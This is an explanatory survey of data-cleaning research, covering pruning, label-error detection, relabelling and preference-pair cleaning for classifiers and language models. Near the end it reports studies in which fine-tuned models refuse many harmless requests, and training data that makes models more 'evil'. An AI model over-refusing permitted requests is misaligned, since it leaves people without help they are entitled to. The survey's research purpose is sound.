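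Removing rare examples can substantially reduce accuracy if rare kinds are common enough in total. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the second most common is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17 percent of the examples are singletons, meaning the only examples from their subpopulations. A learner that fails to fit the singletons, or is trained after they are deleted, ends up about 7 percentage points less accurate than the best possible learner.

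Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory by training thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70 percent of a dataset. For every example, they compared the models trained with and without it. On ImageNet, about 32 percent of the training images had high memorisation scores. Removing those images lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6 points.

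In CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, they found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image made a clear difference to a particular test image. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most about 2 percent of the training set, lowered overall accuracy from 76.1 to 73.5 percent. Nearly all of this loss came from the 888 affected test images, on which accuracy fell from 72.1 to 45.4 percent. Most of these test images depended on a single training image.

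Accuracy on those test images was certain to fall somewhat, since the researchers had picked them for their dependence on the deleted ones. CIFAR-100 also contains many near-duplicate photographs, which produced most of the strongest pairs. But over 80 percent of the influences they found were weaker, and usually linked pictures that looked alike but came from different sets.

There is less evidence for text. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* cites one study that supports the theory in language tasks. It also warns that memorisation can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

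### Hard, rare or wrong

Suppose a dataset labels messages as abusive or harmless. A classifier gives two messages only a 10 percent chance of being harmless, though both carry that label. One uses a slur in a friendly exchange between people who have reclaimed it, and its label is correct. The other is an ordinary threat that an annotator mislabelled. Both have the same loss, −ln 0.1 or about 2.3, and the same error size, so any threshold on these scores will keep both or delete both. Keeping both trains the classifier to treat a threat as harmless, while deleting both may remove the dataset's only example of a reclaimed slur.

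Similar examples can show that the threat is mislabelled. If hundreds of similar threats are labelled "abusive", the one labelled differently is probably a mistake. The friendly exchange has few similar examples to compare it with, but a mislabelled message of an equally unusual kind would also have few. Feldman shows that a learner should memorise a singleton's label even if it might be wrong, as long as it is more likely than any alternative. Checking whether the label is right requires information from outside the dataset. A person who understands the message has that information, so reviewers' time is better spent on isolated, high-loss examples than on those with many similar examples.

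The confusion can ruin a dataset when wrong labels are common. Freese and Theunissen replaced 30 percent of the training labels in three datasets with random ones. EL2N and a score that counts how often a model forgets an example both ranked the mislabeled examples among the most important. Pruning the lowest-ranked examples first therefore deleted good examples and kept the mislabeled ones almost to the end, and accuracy collapsed. Reversing the order fixed the problem, and on two of the datasets the reversed EL2N ranking did about as well as one that used the true list of corrupted labels.

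That repair depends on knowing that hard examples are mostly wrong rather than rare, and the random labels made the repair unusually easy. A randomly changed label usually conflicts with the labels of many similar examples, whereas real annotators tend to make mistakes on unusual items. Image researchers disagree about how well scores work for rare classes. *Data-Centric Long-Tailed Image Recognition* (2023) reports a finding that neither loss nor confidence separates clean examples from mislabelled ones in these classes, and notes that this contradicts other work.

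*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) flipped the labels on the hardest 40 percent of preference examples to test whether they were mislabelled. Performance did not recover, so wrong labels were probably not the main reason these examples were hard. Many of the labels could still have been wrong, though. If a quarter were, flipping all of them would have created three new errors for each one it fixed.

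A curator with separate information about difficulty and correctness can select data better. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) analyses selection by a curator who judges both imperfectly, and derives conditions under which training on a small selected set beats training on the full one. Specialised label-error detectors try to supply the information about correctness.

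### The best filter depends on the compute budget

Deleting an example also matters more when a developer trains for longer. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied models that learn from images paired with captions. They started with 128 million pairs and applied a well-known filter that keeps the 10 percent whose captions best match their images. When models trained on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filtered data gave 7.5 percentage points more accuracy than the unfiltered data. Beyond 450 million pairs, the unfiltered data gave higher accuracy.

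By then, a model trained on the filtered set had gone through each pair about 35 times. Goyal and colleagues model an example's usefulness as halving after a fixed number of repeats, so a new mediocre example eventually becomes more useful than another repeat of a good one. Filtering should therefore be stricter for short training runs than for long ones.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found the same pattern in language models that went through their data only once, so repetition does not fully explain it. The best share of data to keep rose from 3 percent at 10²⁰ floating-point operations of training compute to 30 percent at 10²³. Larger models seem able to learn from noisier text.

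In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether any filter helps when compute is plentiful. They trained language models on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. With enough training, every model of 330 million parameters or more did better on the raw text than on any filtered version, even though the test consisted of clean, educational or machine-written text. The strictest filter left very little to learn from, only 2 percent of the tokens, but the less strict filters left between 13 and 50 percent and also did worse than the raw text.

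Adding documents with shuffled words harmed the smallest models, but most mixtures containing them improved a model with 330 million parameters, probably because a shuffled document still shows which words occur together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to process junk separately from good text, and prove that this happens in a simple linear model.

For a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that training on raw text would start to work better than training on one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, around 2,000 times their figure for the largest existing training runs. The estimate extrapolates from collections of at most 10 billion tokens and covers only one type of model, without any later fine-tuning. Developers gain from quality filters for now, but the results suggest that they should loosen the filters as their compute grows.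 In the cost formulas, this means a higher *b*, and so a higher probability of harm before deletion without review makes sense.

False statements are an exception, because a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" will learn the wrong capital, however large it is. Mohri and colleagues searched the web text for documents on four exam subjects and had a language model judge whether they supported or contradicted the correct answers. Supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one, so the researchers expect false statements to do little damage overall.

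### What applies to safety flags

Pruning scores rank items by how much they add to accuracy, while safety flags select items by topic or behaviour, so the two can conflict on dangerous topics. For example, a clear and correct protocol for growing a pathogen would improve a model's biology, so an ideal pruning score would rank it highly. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering out a domain makes models improve more slowly on it as compute grows. This slowdown is the purpose of a safety filter, although it would be a loss for a quality filter.

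For the same reason, the case for unfiltered web text doesn't count against safety filters. Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predict ordinary text, and a model can get better at that while learning things its developers don't want it to know. Their exception for false statements is more relevant. Like the sentence about Copenhagen, a fine-tuning conversation in which the assistant helps with a crime looks like good training data but teaches the wrong response, and more compute would probably not make it harmless.

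Pruning research does apply to collateral loss, since documents that a safety filter flags by mistake are ordinary training data. If a filter wrongly deletes 5 percent of a large corpus and its mistakes are scattered, the power law above implies that the error rises by less than 1 percent of its value. If the mistakes fall on rare kinds of text, the CIFAR-100 result is a better guide. A test of general ability might show a drop of two or three points, or none, while the model gets much worse on the affected subjects. To find such damage, developers need to test the model on the kinds of harmless text that the filter tends to delete.

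They also need to check all their filters together. A keyword list might remove half the documents on a rare disease, and a quality filter might remove the rest. Each filter would look acceptable when audited alone, because it would leave some documents on the disease. Keeping a random tenth of the flagged documents, similar to Ayed and Hayou's repair, would preserve some examples of every common kind. That is reasonable for clumsy writing or mild profanity, but not for weapons protocols, where one remaining copy may be enough to teach the method.

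## Experiments on mislabelled examples: delete, relabel or ask people

Confident learning, the most widely used method for detecting label errors, needs only the labelled dataset and a classifier. To see how it works, suppose 10,000 messages are labelled "abusive" or "harmless" and some of the labels are wrong.

1. Train a classifier on part of the dataset and apply it to the rest, then rotate the parts until every message has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
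2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over all the messages labelled with it. This average becomes the threshold for the class. It might be 0.7 for "abusive".
3. Count a message labelled "harmless" as truly abusive if the model gives "abusive" a probability of at least 0.7. Counting every message this way gives a table of given labels against estimated true labels, and so an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
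4. If the estimate is 4 percent, flag the 400 messages with the lowest margin:

$$\text{margin} = \hat{p}(\text{given label}) - \max_{\text{other labels}} \hat{p}(\text{label})$$

If the model gives a message labelled "harmless" a 90 percent probability of being abusive, the message has a margin of −0.8. The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, a tiger may be more likely to be labelled "cheetah" than "CD player", but every photograph of a tiger has the same chance of being labelled "cheetah".

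### How often the flags are right

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten popular datasets and paid crowd workers to check the flagged examples. Five workers saw each example with its given label and the label the model predicted, and said whether the given label, the predicted label, both or neither fitted. A given label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it.

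In *Wake Vision*, Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024) used the same method on almost six million photographs labelled for whether they show a person, and checked the flags on the validation and test images by hand. The table compares the results. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers checked a random sample of the flags.

| Dataset | Flags checked | Given label wrong | Model's preferred label right |
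|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 20% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2,235 | 26% | 14% |
| Caltech-256 (photographs) | 2,360 | 19% | 9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 54% | 26% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 75% | 42% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 88% | 24% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 55% | 13% |
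| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 73% | 30% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 90% | not reported |
| Wake Vision, validation | 632 | 13% (81) | 13% |
| Wake Vision, test | 1,672 | 16% (267) | 16% |

The average precision across the first ten datasets is 51 percent. Banbury and colleagues got so many false positives that they judged it impossible to clean the labels without human checking, which they considered too laborious for the much larger training sets.

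The gap is smaller than it looks, because the two teams counted errors differently. Northcutt and colleagues also counted a label as wrong if the workers could not agree on any answer, which happened with 552 of the 725 "errors" in IMDB. Wake Vision has only two labels, so every error there has an obvious correction. The last column is therefore the fairer comparison, and Wake Vision does slightly better there than most of the photograph datasets.

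How often flags are right also depends on how common errors are in the dataset. The workers confirmed errors in 0.15 percent of MNIST and about 0.5 percent of CIFAR-10, but in an estimated 10 percent of QuickDraw, where flags were right far more often. Confident learning found errors in about 0.5 percent of Wake Vision images. But AudioSet and 20news also had confirmed error rates of only about 1 percent, and nearly nine in ten of their flags were right.

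Wake Vision probably also suffered because its remaining errors are hard for any model to detect. Its labels come from an older dataset in which a model proposed the objects in each picture and people verified the proposals. If the first model missed a person, that person usually stayed unlabelled, and a second model may well miss them too. Meanwhile, a painting of a person is correctly labelled "no person" under the dataset's rules, but it can easily look like a mistake. Northcutt and colleagues found similar false positives, such as an "airplane" photographed from inside the cockpit. Pruning scores also confuse these rare but correct examples with errors.

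Confident learning also misses many errors. Experts examined 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet pictures, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with five seconds for crowd workers. They found label errors in 41 percent of the flagged pictures and 16 percent of the unflagged ones. Because 89 percent of ImageNet was unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate of its error rate from 6 percent to nearly 20 percent. On these figures, confident learning flagged only about a quarter of the errors. It flagged about 40 percent of the clearest errors, where the experts preferred the model's label to the given one.

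### Acting on the flags without a person

The table also shows that automatically relabelling all 275 flagged examples in CIFAR-10 with the model's predicted labels would have corrected 18 labels and replaced 221 correct ones with wrong ones. In ImageNet, it would have corrected 1,428 labels and replaced 2,524 correct ones with wrong ones. Corrections would have outnumbered new errors only in QuickDraw, 20news and Amazon Reviews.

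Deleting a good example by mistake does less harm than giving it a wrong label, because the model then learns something false from it. Brodley and Friedl (2011) measured how well deletion tolerates mistakes in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, first published in 1999. They swapped labels between classes that experts considered easy to confuse, then trained three simple classifiers to find the swaps. A majority filter deleted an example if at least two of the three classifiers predicted a different label, and a consensus filter deleted it only if all three did.

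In satellite land-cover data, they corrupted about 106 of 3,063 training labels. The majority filter deleted 569 examples, of which 101 were corrupted, and the consensus filter deleted 266, of which 92 were corrupted. More than four in five of the majority filter's deletions were apparently mistakes, although some of the original labels may have been wrong too. These mistaken deletions did almost no harm. The corruption lowered a classifier's score from 87.3 to 84.2 percent, and filtering raised it to 87.3 percent with the majority filter and 87.4 percent with the consensus filter.

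The consensus filter's stricter condition for deletion became a drawback as more labels were corrupted. When about 29 percent of the labels were wrong, the consensus filter kept 66 percent of the bad examples and the majority filter kept 37 percent. Accuracy was 72.9 percent with the consensus filter, 75.0 percent with the majority filter and 67.3 percent with no filter. Brodley and Friedl recommend majority filters when data are abundant and consensus filters when data are scarce.

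Another of their datasets rated days in an Australian region on a scale from no fire to severe fire. Before the researchers corrupted any data, the majority filter cut the 972 fire days to about 49 and deleted nearly every day in the two most severe classes. A decision tree trained on the filtered data had higher overall accuracy than one trained on all the data, because it predicted "no fire" nearly every time and about 70 percent of the test days had no fire. A curator who looked only at overall accuracy would have approved the filter. Anyone building a detector for a rare danger should check each class separately, before and after cleaning.

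Li, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *CleanML*, tested automatic cleaning across 14 datasets and seven kinds of classifier. Cleaning the training labels with software based on confident learning improved the classifier in 17 of 91 tests, made it worse in 20 and made no significant difference in 54. Most of these datasets had artificial errors in at most 5 percent of the labels, so there was little to gain. In the one dataset with real mistakes made by annotators, a collection of clothing reviews, labels corrected by people gave a better classifier than automatic cleaning did, though this is a single comparison.

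The same study also tested deletion on records with missing values and on suspected duplicates. Filling in missing values with guesses produced better classifiers than deleting the records in 143 of 294 tests and worse ones in 71. Removing suspected duplicates made classifiers worse in 25 of 112 tests and better in 12. Li and colleagues attribute the harm to the loss of useful data when detectors mistook distinct records for duplicates.

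Whether to delete a whole example or only its suspect labels also matters. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets*, Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues (2023) worked with pictures that carry several labels each. One set held 224,316 chest X-rays labelled for 14 findings, and another held 86,599 satellite images labelled for six kinds of facility that emit methane. Deleting every picture with a low overall label score worked poorly. Deleting only the suspect labels and keeping the picture for its other labels worked better, since a doubtful label for fluid in the lungs is little evidence of whether the label for an enlarged heart is right.

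Cleaning helped most with roughly 4,000 to 20,000 pictures and helped less as the datasets grew. With 5 percent of the X-rays, it raised the score for detecting an enlarged heart by 3.3 points on a 100-point scale (the area under the ROC curve) and lowered the score for fluid in the lungs by 0.5. With a quarter or more of the X-rays, cleaning seemed to harm detection of one finding, consolidation. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that larger datasets make a model less sensitive to errors, while the detector still deletes some good labels. They did not test relabelling.

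### When a model can correct the labels

Wake Vision lets researchers compare deletion and relabelling at a much larger scale. It has two training sets, one of 5.8 million images with an estimated 15.2 percent of labels wrong, and one of 1.2 million images with 6.8 percent wrong. People had verified all the labels in the smaller set. Banbury and colleagues trained the same small model in four ways and tested each version on the same images.

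| Training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Large set with its original labels | 80.8% |
| Smaller, cleaner set only | 84.9% |
| Large set with labels from a model trained on the cleaner set | 85.0% |
| Large set first, then the cleaner set | 85.7% |

Training without the noisy set gave almost the same result as relabelling all of it by machine. The best result came from training on the noisy images with their original labels and then finishing on the cleaner ones, though that model also trained for longer. Relabelling worked here but would have badly damaged CIFAR-10, probably because the noisy set had many more errors to fix and the relabelling model had been trained on labels that people had verified.

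A 2025 competition produced a similar result. One participant's correction method reduced the estimated error rate of the large set from 15.2 to 9.8 percent. Training on the corrected set raised a model's test accuracy from 82.3 to 87.1 percent, and the share of people it found in the test images from 76.7 to 86.5 percent. Automatic correction therefore repaired about a third of the errors in millions of images, but the corrected labels were still less accurate than the labels people had verified.

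Whether a model can correct its own training labels depends on the kind of mistake. In *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024) studied a model that adds small decision trees one at a time, a standard choice for tables of records. Early in training, the model mostly predicted the true labels despite errors in the labels it was learning from, but it gradually learned those errors. When they swapped 10 percent of the labels between pairs of classes, the model's predictions were as likely to match the wrong label as the true one after about 60 rounds. One of their correction methods replaces a label when the model's predictions from recent rounds strongly favour another, so it matters when in training the correction is made.

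They introduced the mistakes at random within each class, as most such experiments do. Random errors give a model little pattern to learn, and large models lose little accuracy from them. When Banbury and colleagues raised the error rate from about 7 to 15 percent by flipping labels at random, their smallest model lost 1.3 points of accuracy and their largest lost 0.5.

Real labelling mistakes are often consistent, and a more powerful model can then be worse at finding them. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers on the ImageNet pictures whose labels the crowd workers had corrected. The model that ranked first by the original, wrong labels ranked 29th by the corrected ones, and the model that ranked last moved up to first. The larger models seem to have learned the original labellers' consistent mistakes. A detector built on such a model would predict the same wrong labels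 and fail to flag them.

### Choosing which labels people should check

If a person is to correct labels, the order of checking matters. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank items by how strongly the model disagrees with the label, minus how ambiguous the item seems:

$$\Phi = -\sum_c \hat{l}_c \log p_c \;-\; \Big(-\sum_c p_c \log p_c\Big)$$

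Here $\hat{l}_c$ is the share of the labels collected so far that are class *c*, and $p_c$ is the model's probability for that class. The first term is large when the model assigns the current label a low probability, and the second is large when the model spreads its probability over many classes.

Suppose two pictures in a ten-class dataset are labelled "cat", and the model gives "cat" a 10 percent chance for both. It gives "dog" the remaining 90 percent for the first picture, but gives every class 10 percent for the second. The first term is 2.3 for both pictures. Subtracting the second term leaves a score of 2.0 for the first picture and zero for the second. The probable dog is reviewed first because one or two more opinions should settle its label, whereas reviewers could disagree about the other picture for a long time. The procedure collects labels for the chosen picture from different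 people until one label has a majority, then moves to the next picture.

The ranking was tested in simulations based on real annotators' answers. One dataset held 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 51 people. The other held 26,684 chest X-rays, which were first labelled by software that read the medical reports and later reassessed by radiologists. To reach 90 percent correct labels, a basic version of the method needed a third as many new labels as random checking on the X-rays, and 40 percent as many on the photographs. Better versions were up to four times as efficient as random checking. The ambiguity term made little difference on the X-rays, perhaps because there were only two possible labels.

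Checking labels improved the finished model less if it had first learned from unlabelled pictures. With 30 percent of the labels wrong, an ordinary photograph classifier scored 64.1 percent. A training method designed to resist wrong labels raised this to 67.0 percent without human help, and checking about a third of the images raised it to 70.9 percent. Entirely correct labels would have given 73.6 percent. A classifier that had first learned from unlabelled pictures scored 78.7 percent with the wrong labels and 80.3 percent after checking. Today's language models also learn from a lot of unlabelled text before fine-tuning, so they may tolerate scattered errors similarly well.

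The items most useful for correcting a dataset may also differ from those most useful for improving a model. Bernhardt and colleagues tried a standard ranking that favours items on which a model's possible predictions disagree most. With the same number of new labels, it improved the classifier about as much as their own ranking but corrected considerably fewer mistakes. A team that wants a trustworthy dataset should therefore check different items from a team that only wants a better model.

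The simulated reviewers drew their answers from the same distribution that defined the correct labels, so the experiments could not test what happens when reviewers share a bias. Bernhardt and colleagues also warn that random checking can work better once more than half the labels are wrong.

They advise checking the evaluation data first. When 40 percent of the evaluation labels were wrong, the worse of two models scored slightly higher, at 46.5 percent against 45.9 percent, although its true accuracy was 65.8 percent and the other model's was 69.9 percent. Relabelling the top-ranked 10 percent of the evaluation images was just enough to put the two models in the right order, and 87 percent of those images had been mislabelled.

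After confident learning gave poor results, Banbury and colleagues paid to have three people label each of about 70,000 validation and test images, at 10 cents per image or roughly $7,000. This relabelling left an estimated 2.2 percent of the labels wrong. Relabelling the training images in the same way would have cost about $600,000. At 10 cents per image, having people check only the flagged images would have cost between 60 and 80 cents for each label corrected.

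### Where the right label is disputed

All these experiments need a correct answer to check each flag against. Five people can usually provide one for a photograph of a tiger, but safety labels often depend on rules that people apply differently. Reviewers may disagree about whether a joke about violence counts as a threat, or whether advice about drug doses is medical help or dangerous. Adding reviewers will produce a majority, but that majority may only show which reading of the rule is more popular. Even on the much simpler question asked about the film reviews, workers could not agree on 42 percent of the flagged reviews.

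Even a clear rule can change with the dataset's purpose. Wake Vision's software, for example, lets users exclude paintings of people instead of labelling them "no person". Preference labels record which of two answers someone liked better, and they can also be right for one purpose and wrong for another.

Label-error detectors look for departures from a dataset's pattern, so they are particularly weak at catching mistakes that most annotators share. Suppose annotators marked 95 of 100 friendly uses of a reclaimed slur as abusive, and only five annotators understood the context. A classifier trained on those labels will predict "abusive" for all 100 messages, and confident learning may flag the five correct labels. Automatic deletion would remove the only correctly labelled examples, and automatic relabelling would make all 100 labels wrong. Reviewers who share the misunderstanding would approve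 either change. The curator would have to settle the labelling rule with people who know how the word is used, then have them recheck a sample that includes unflagged messages.

Correcting a label also helps only when a model learns from the label, as a detector does. In pretraining, the model learns from the text itself. Relabelling a document that explains how to make a weapon doesn't change what the model learns from it, so the experiments on relabelling offer little guidance for pretraining.

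## Experiments on fine-tuning and preference data

Developers fine-tune language models on demonstrations and preference pairs. A demonstration is a request with one answer for the model to imitate. A preference pair is a request with two answers and a label recording which one a person or another model preferred. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so a wrong label teaches the model to favour the worse answer. A curator can correct such a pair by swapping the two answers, which researchers call flipping the label.

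### How a pair gets flagged

One option is to score both answers with a judge model, usually a large language model. The curator flags the pair if the rejected answer scores higher.

Another option is a reward model, which learns from preference pairs to give any answer a numerical score. For a request *x* with preferred answer *y*₁ and rejected answer *y*₂, the reward gap is:

$$\text{gap} = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

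A standard reward model uses 1/(1 + e^(−gap)) as the probability that the chosen answer is better, where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. A gap of −2 gives the recorded label only a 12 percent chance of being right. Flagging the pairs with the smallest gaps resembles confident learning, since both methods look for labels to which a model assigns a low probability. A committee of several reward models can also flag a pair if most or all of them score the rejected answer higher.

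Gradient-based attribution doesn't ask whether a label looks right. It estimates what training on an example would do to the model. An example's gradient gives the direction in which training on it would move the model's weights. If that direction matches the gradient of a harmful answer, training on the example should also make the harmful answer more likely, even if the two texts have nothing in common. The usual formula is:

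$$\text{influence} = g_{\text{target}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,g_{\text{train}}$$

The two *g* terms are the gradients of the harmful answer and the training example, and *H* adjusts for how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Many methods leave out *H* and multiply the gradients directly. Storing a gradient for every example takes a lot of space, but *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compressed the gradients enough to search 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a model with 70 billion parameters.

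### Deleting flagged pairs or flipping them

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 automatic cleaning methods on four preference datasets, in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each cleaned dataset and had a separate reward model score its answers. The table shows the average scores when a committee of six reward models flagged pairs by majority vote.

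| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs deleted | Flagged pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Five of the detectors had both a deleting and a flipping version, which gives 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Deletion scored higher than flipping in 16 of them. Deletion beat the uncleaned dataset in 13, while flipping did so in only three.

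Two of the four exceptions were small differences on UltraFeedback. The other two came from a committee that had to be unanimous, where flipping scored higher than deletion on Anthropic-HH (6.84 to 6.28) and HelpSteer2 (5.37 to 5.21). Unanimously flagged labels are the most likely to be reversed, so flipping might be expected to work best on them. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, acting on unanimous votes roughly halved the score, whether the pairs were flipped (3.20) or deleted (3.27). A unanimous committee flags only some of the pairs that a majority flags, so it is strange that deleting the smaller set lowered the score so much when deleting the larger one raised it. The scores have no error bars, and the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single result.

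The collapse after flipping on PKU-SafeRLHF also looks milder on the benchmark's other measure, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of the model trained on uncleaned data. GPT-4o rated the cleaned model's answers at least as good 55 percent of the time after flipping and 77 percent of the time after deletion.

Yeh and Li looked at 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs from HelpSteer2 to find out why flipping fails. Many flagged pairs had poor requests, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or an instruction to write product descriptions that gave no information about the product. Both answers to such a request tend to be generic or made up, so swapping them fixes nothing. Other flagged pairs had correct labels, which flipping made wrong.

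Pairs in which both answers are harmful also explain why the committee outperformed a single judge. A single judge choosing between two harmful answers agrees with the recorded label about half the time, and when it does, the pair stays in the dataset. The committee's members tend to disagree on such pairs, which makes deletion more likely.

With other training methods, deletion by majority vote also raised the average score in 30 of 32 combinations of method and dataset. With other base models, it helped every model on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but only about half of them on the other two datasets.

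These results call for caution partly because a reward model graded the results of cleaning by other reward models, and they may all favor the same kinds of responses. When GPT-4o compared the results instead, keeping only the more complex requests worked slightly better than the majority vote on two datasets. It is also unknown how many flags were correct, because these datasets have no verified labels. The benchmark did not include human review. A person could have flipped the reversed labels, deleted the pointless requests and kept the correct pairs, whereas each automatic method treated every flagged pair the same way.

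### Sending only the hard pairs to people

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to select which pairs people should label. GPT-4o first labels every pair in a quarter of the dataset, and the reward model is trained on those labels. The method keeps GPT-4o's label where the reward gap is large and positive, and flips it automatically where the gap is strongly negative. People label the pairs with gaps just above the flipped group's, where GPT-4o's mistakes are still common.

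The next reward model trains on the human-labelled pairs, each repeated several times, and on machine-labelled pairs well away from the doubtful region. After several rounds, the last reward model labels the whole dataset.

On Anthropic-HH, this raised the reward model's accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7 percent to 89.6 percent, with human labels for 6 percent of the dataset (about 9,700 of 161,000 pairs). On a set of Reddit post summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 88.0 percent with human labels for 7 percent. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs on the first dataset and 5.3 times on the second.

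How corrections enter training matters as much as which pairs people see. In a test that started from a weaker model's labels, accuracy on Anthropic-HH rose from 75.0 to 87.7 percent over five rounds when training repeated the human labels and held back doubtful machine labels. It reached only 75.8 percent with the human labels but neither of those steps, and 75.7 percent without human labels. A few thousand corrections apparently make little difference if the surrounding data still contains many of the same mistakes.

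These savings come from a simulation that used the labels already in the datasets as the "human" labels. Xu and colleagues first cleaned those labels by training a reward model on all the original human labels, flipping the 20 to 25 percent that didn't match its predictions, and treating the result as the truth. The simulated annotators therefore never made a mistake, and their labels were probably easier than usual for another reward model to learn. The savings could be much smaller with real annotators.

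The cleaning step also supports flipping. A model trained on the flipped Anthropic-HH labels beat its starting point in 55.7 percent of comparisons, against 51.0 percent with the original labels. However, Yeh and Li found that flipping the pairs with the smallest reward gaps in the same dataset lowered the average score from 6.00 to 5.25. The two studies used different models and measures, so flipping may help in some setups and harm in others. A developer who wants to flip labels automatically should first compare flipping with deletion on their own data.

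### Deletion with and without human review

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) compared automatic deletion with human review on the same examples, though on a very small scale. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 safety examples, half pairing a harmful request with a refusal and half pairing a harmless request with a helpful answer.

Their detector represents the model's tendency to refuse as a weighted sum of 75 internal features, each roughly tracking a type of content, such as violence or requests for facts. They simulated one training step on each example and measured how the weights changed. They flagged a refusal if it pushed the model away from refusing by more than the median helpful answer did, and a helpful answer if it pushed the model towards refusing by more than the median refusal did.

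This threshold flagged 86 of the 200 examples, and the automatic version deleted them all. For the reviewed version, two of the researchers independently examined the 48 refusals that had moved the model most strongly in the unexpected direction. They checked the ten features each refusal had affected most, and marked the refusal for deletion if it had not pushed any relevant feature in the right direction. One refusal of a crude sexual question, for example, had mainly made the model more likely to refuse ordinary requests for information. The review led to 34 deletions.

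A language model then judged the answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The refusal counts in the table follow from the published precision and recall.

| Training data | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| 86 deleted by threshold | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| 34 deleted after review | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

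Automatic deletion removed 43 percent of the dataset and raised accuracy by half a percentage point, while review removed 17 percent and raised it by 4.5 points. The difference in accuracy between the two methods comes from eight harmless requests that the model no longer refused after review, which could be chance. A second measure, based on the probability of a refusal across 5,000 requests, was also highest after review, at 86.7 percent, compared with 84.3 for the full dataset and 84.2 after automatic deletion.

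The main doubt remains after the larger test, because the datasets also differed in their balance of refusals and helpful answers. The reviewers deleted only refusals, leaving 66 refusals and 100 helpful answers, while the threshold left 53 refusals and 61 helpful answers. A model trained on proportionally fewer refusals should refuse fewer harmless requests, regardless of which ones were removed from the data. Deleting 34 refusals at random might have produced much of the same gain, but Habibi and colleagues did not run that control. They also trained each version only once, and they chose the deletions using requests from a pool that overlapped with the test set. The two reviewers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

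The result is weak evidence that review is better, but one person can check 48 examples in a day, even at ten minutes each. Habibi and colleagues conclude that their flags work best for choosing which examples people should check. None of the three fine-tuned models matched the original model's accuracy, because they all refused far more harmless requests. Adding more helpful answers might have improved the dataset more than deleting anything.

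### Deletion by attribution score alone

Attribution can also be used to remove data without human reviewers. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly each training example pushes a model towards a trait such as "evil", which they represent as a direction in the model's internal activations. They tested this on four datasets in which half the examples were bad: offensive opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or faulty maths. Deleting the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the models substantially less evil, as rated by a language model.

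Some examples were much more harmful than others. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could produce a model more evil than training on the whole mixture. A faster score, which measures how strongly an example activates the trait without using gradients, took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples instead of 1,170 seconds. This score worked well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour being tested, but sometimes failed completely on the faulty maths.

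The score that takes little compute did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, about 2 to 3 percent of which are toxic. This raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 percent of examples with the safest scores gave the same 67 for instructions and an evil score of 0.8. Deleting 95 percent of the dataset without anyone reading it therefore did not reduce the gain in following instructions. However, a single test of conversation could easily miss the loss of rarer skills.

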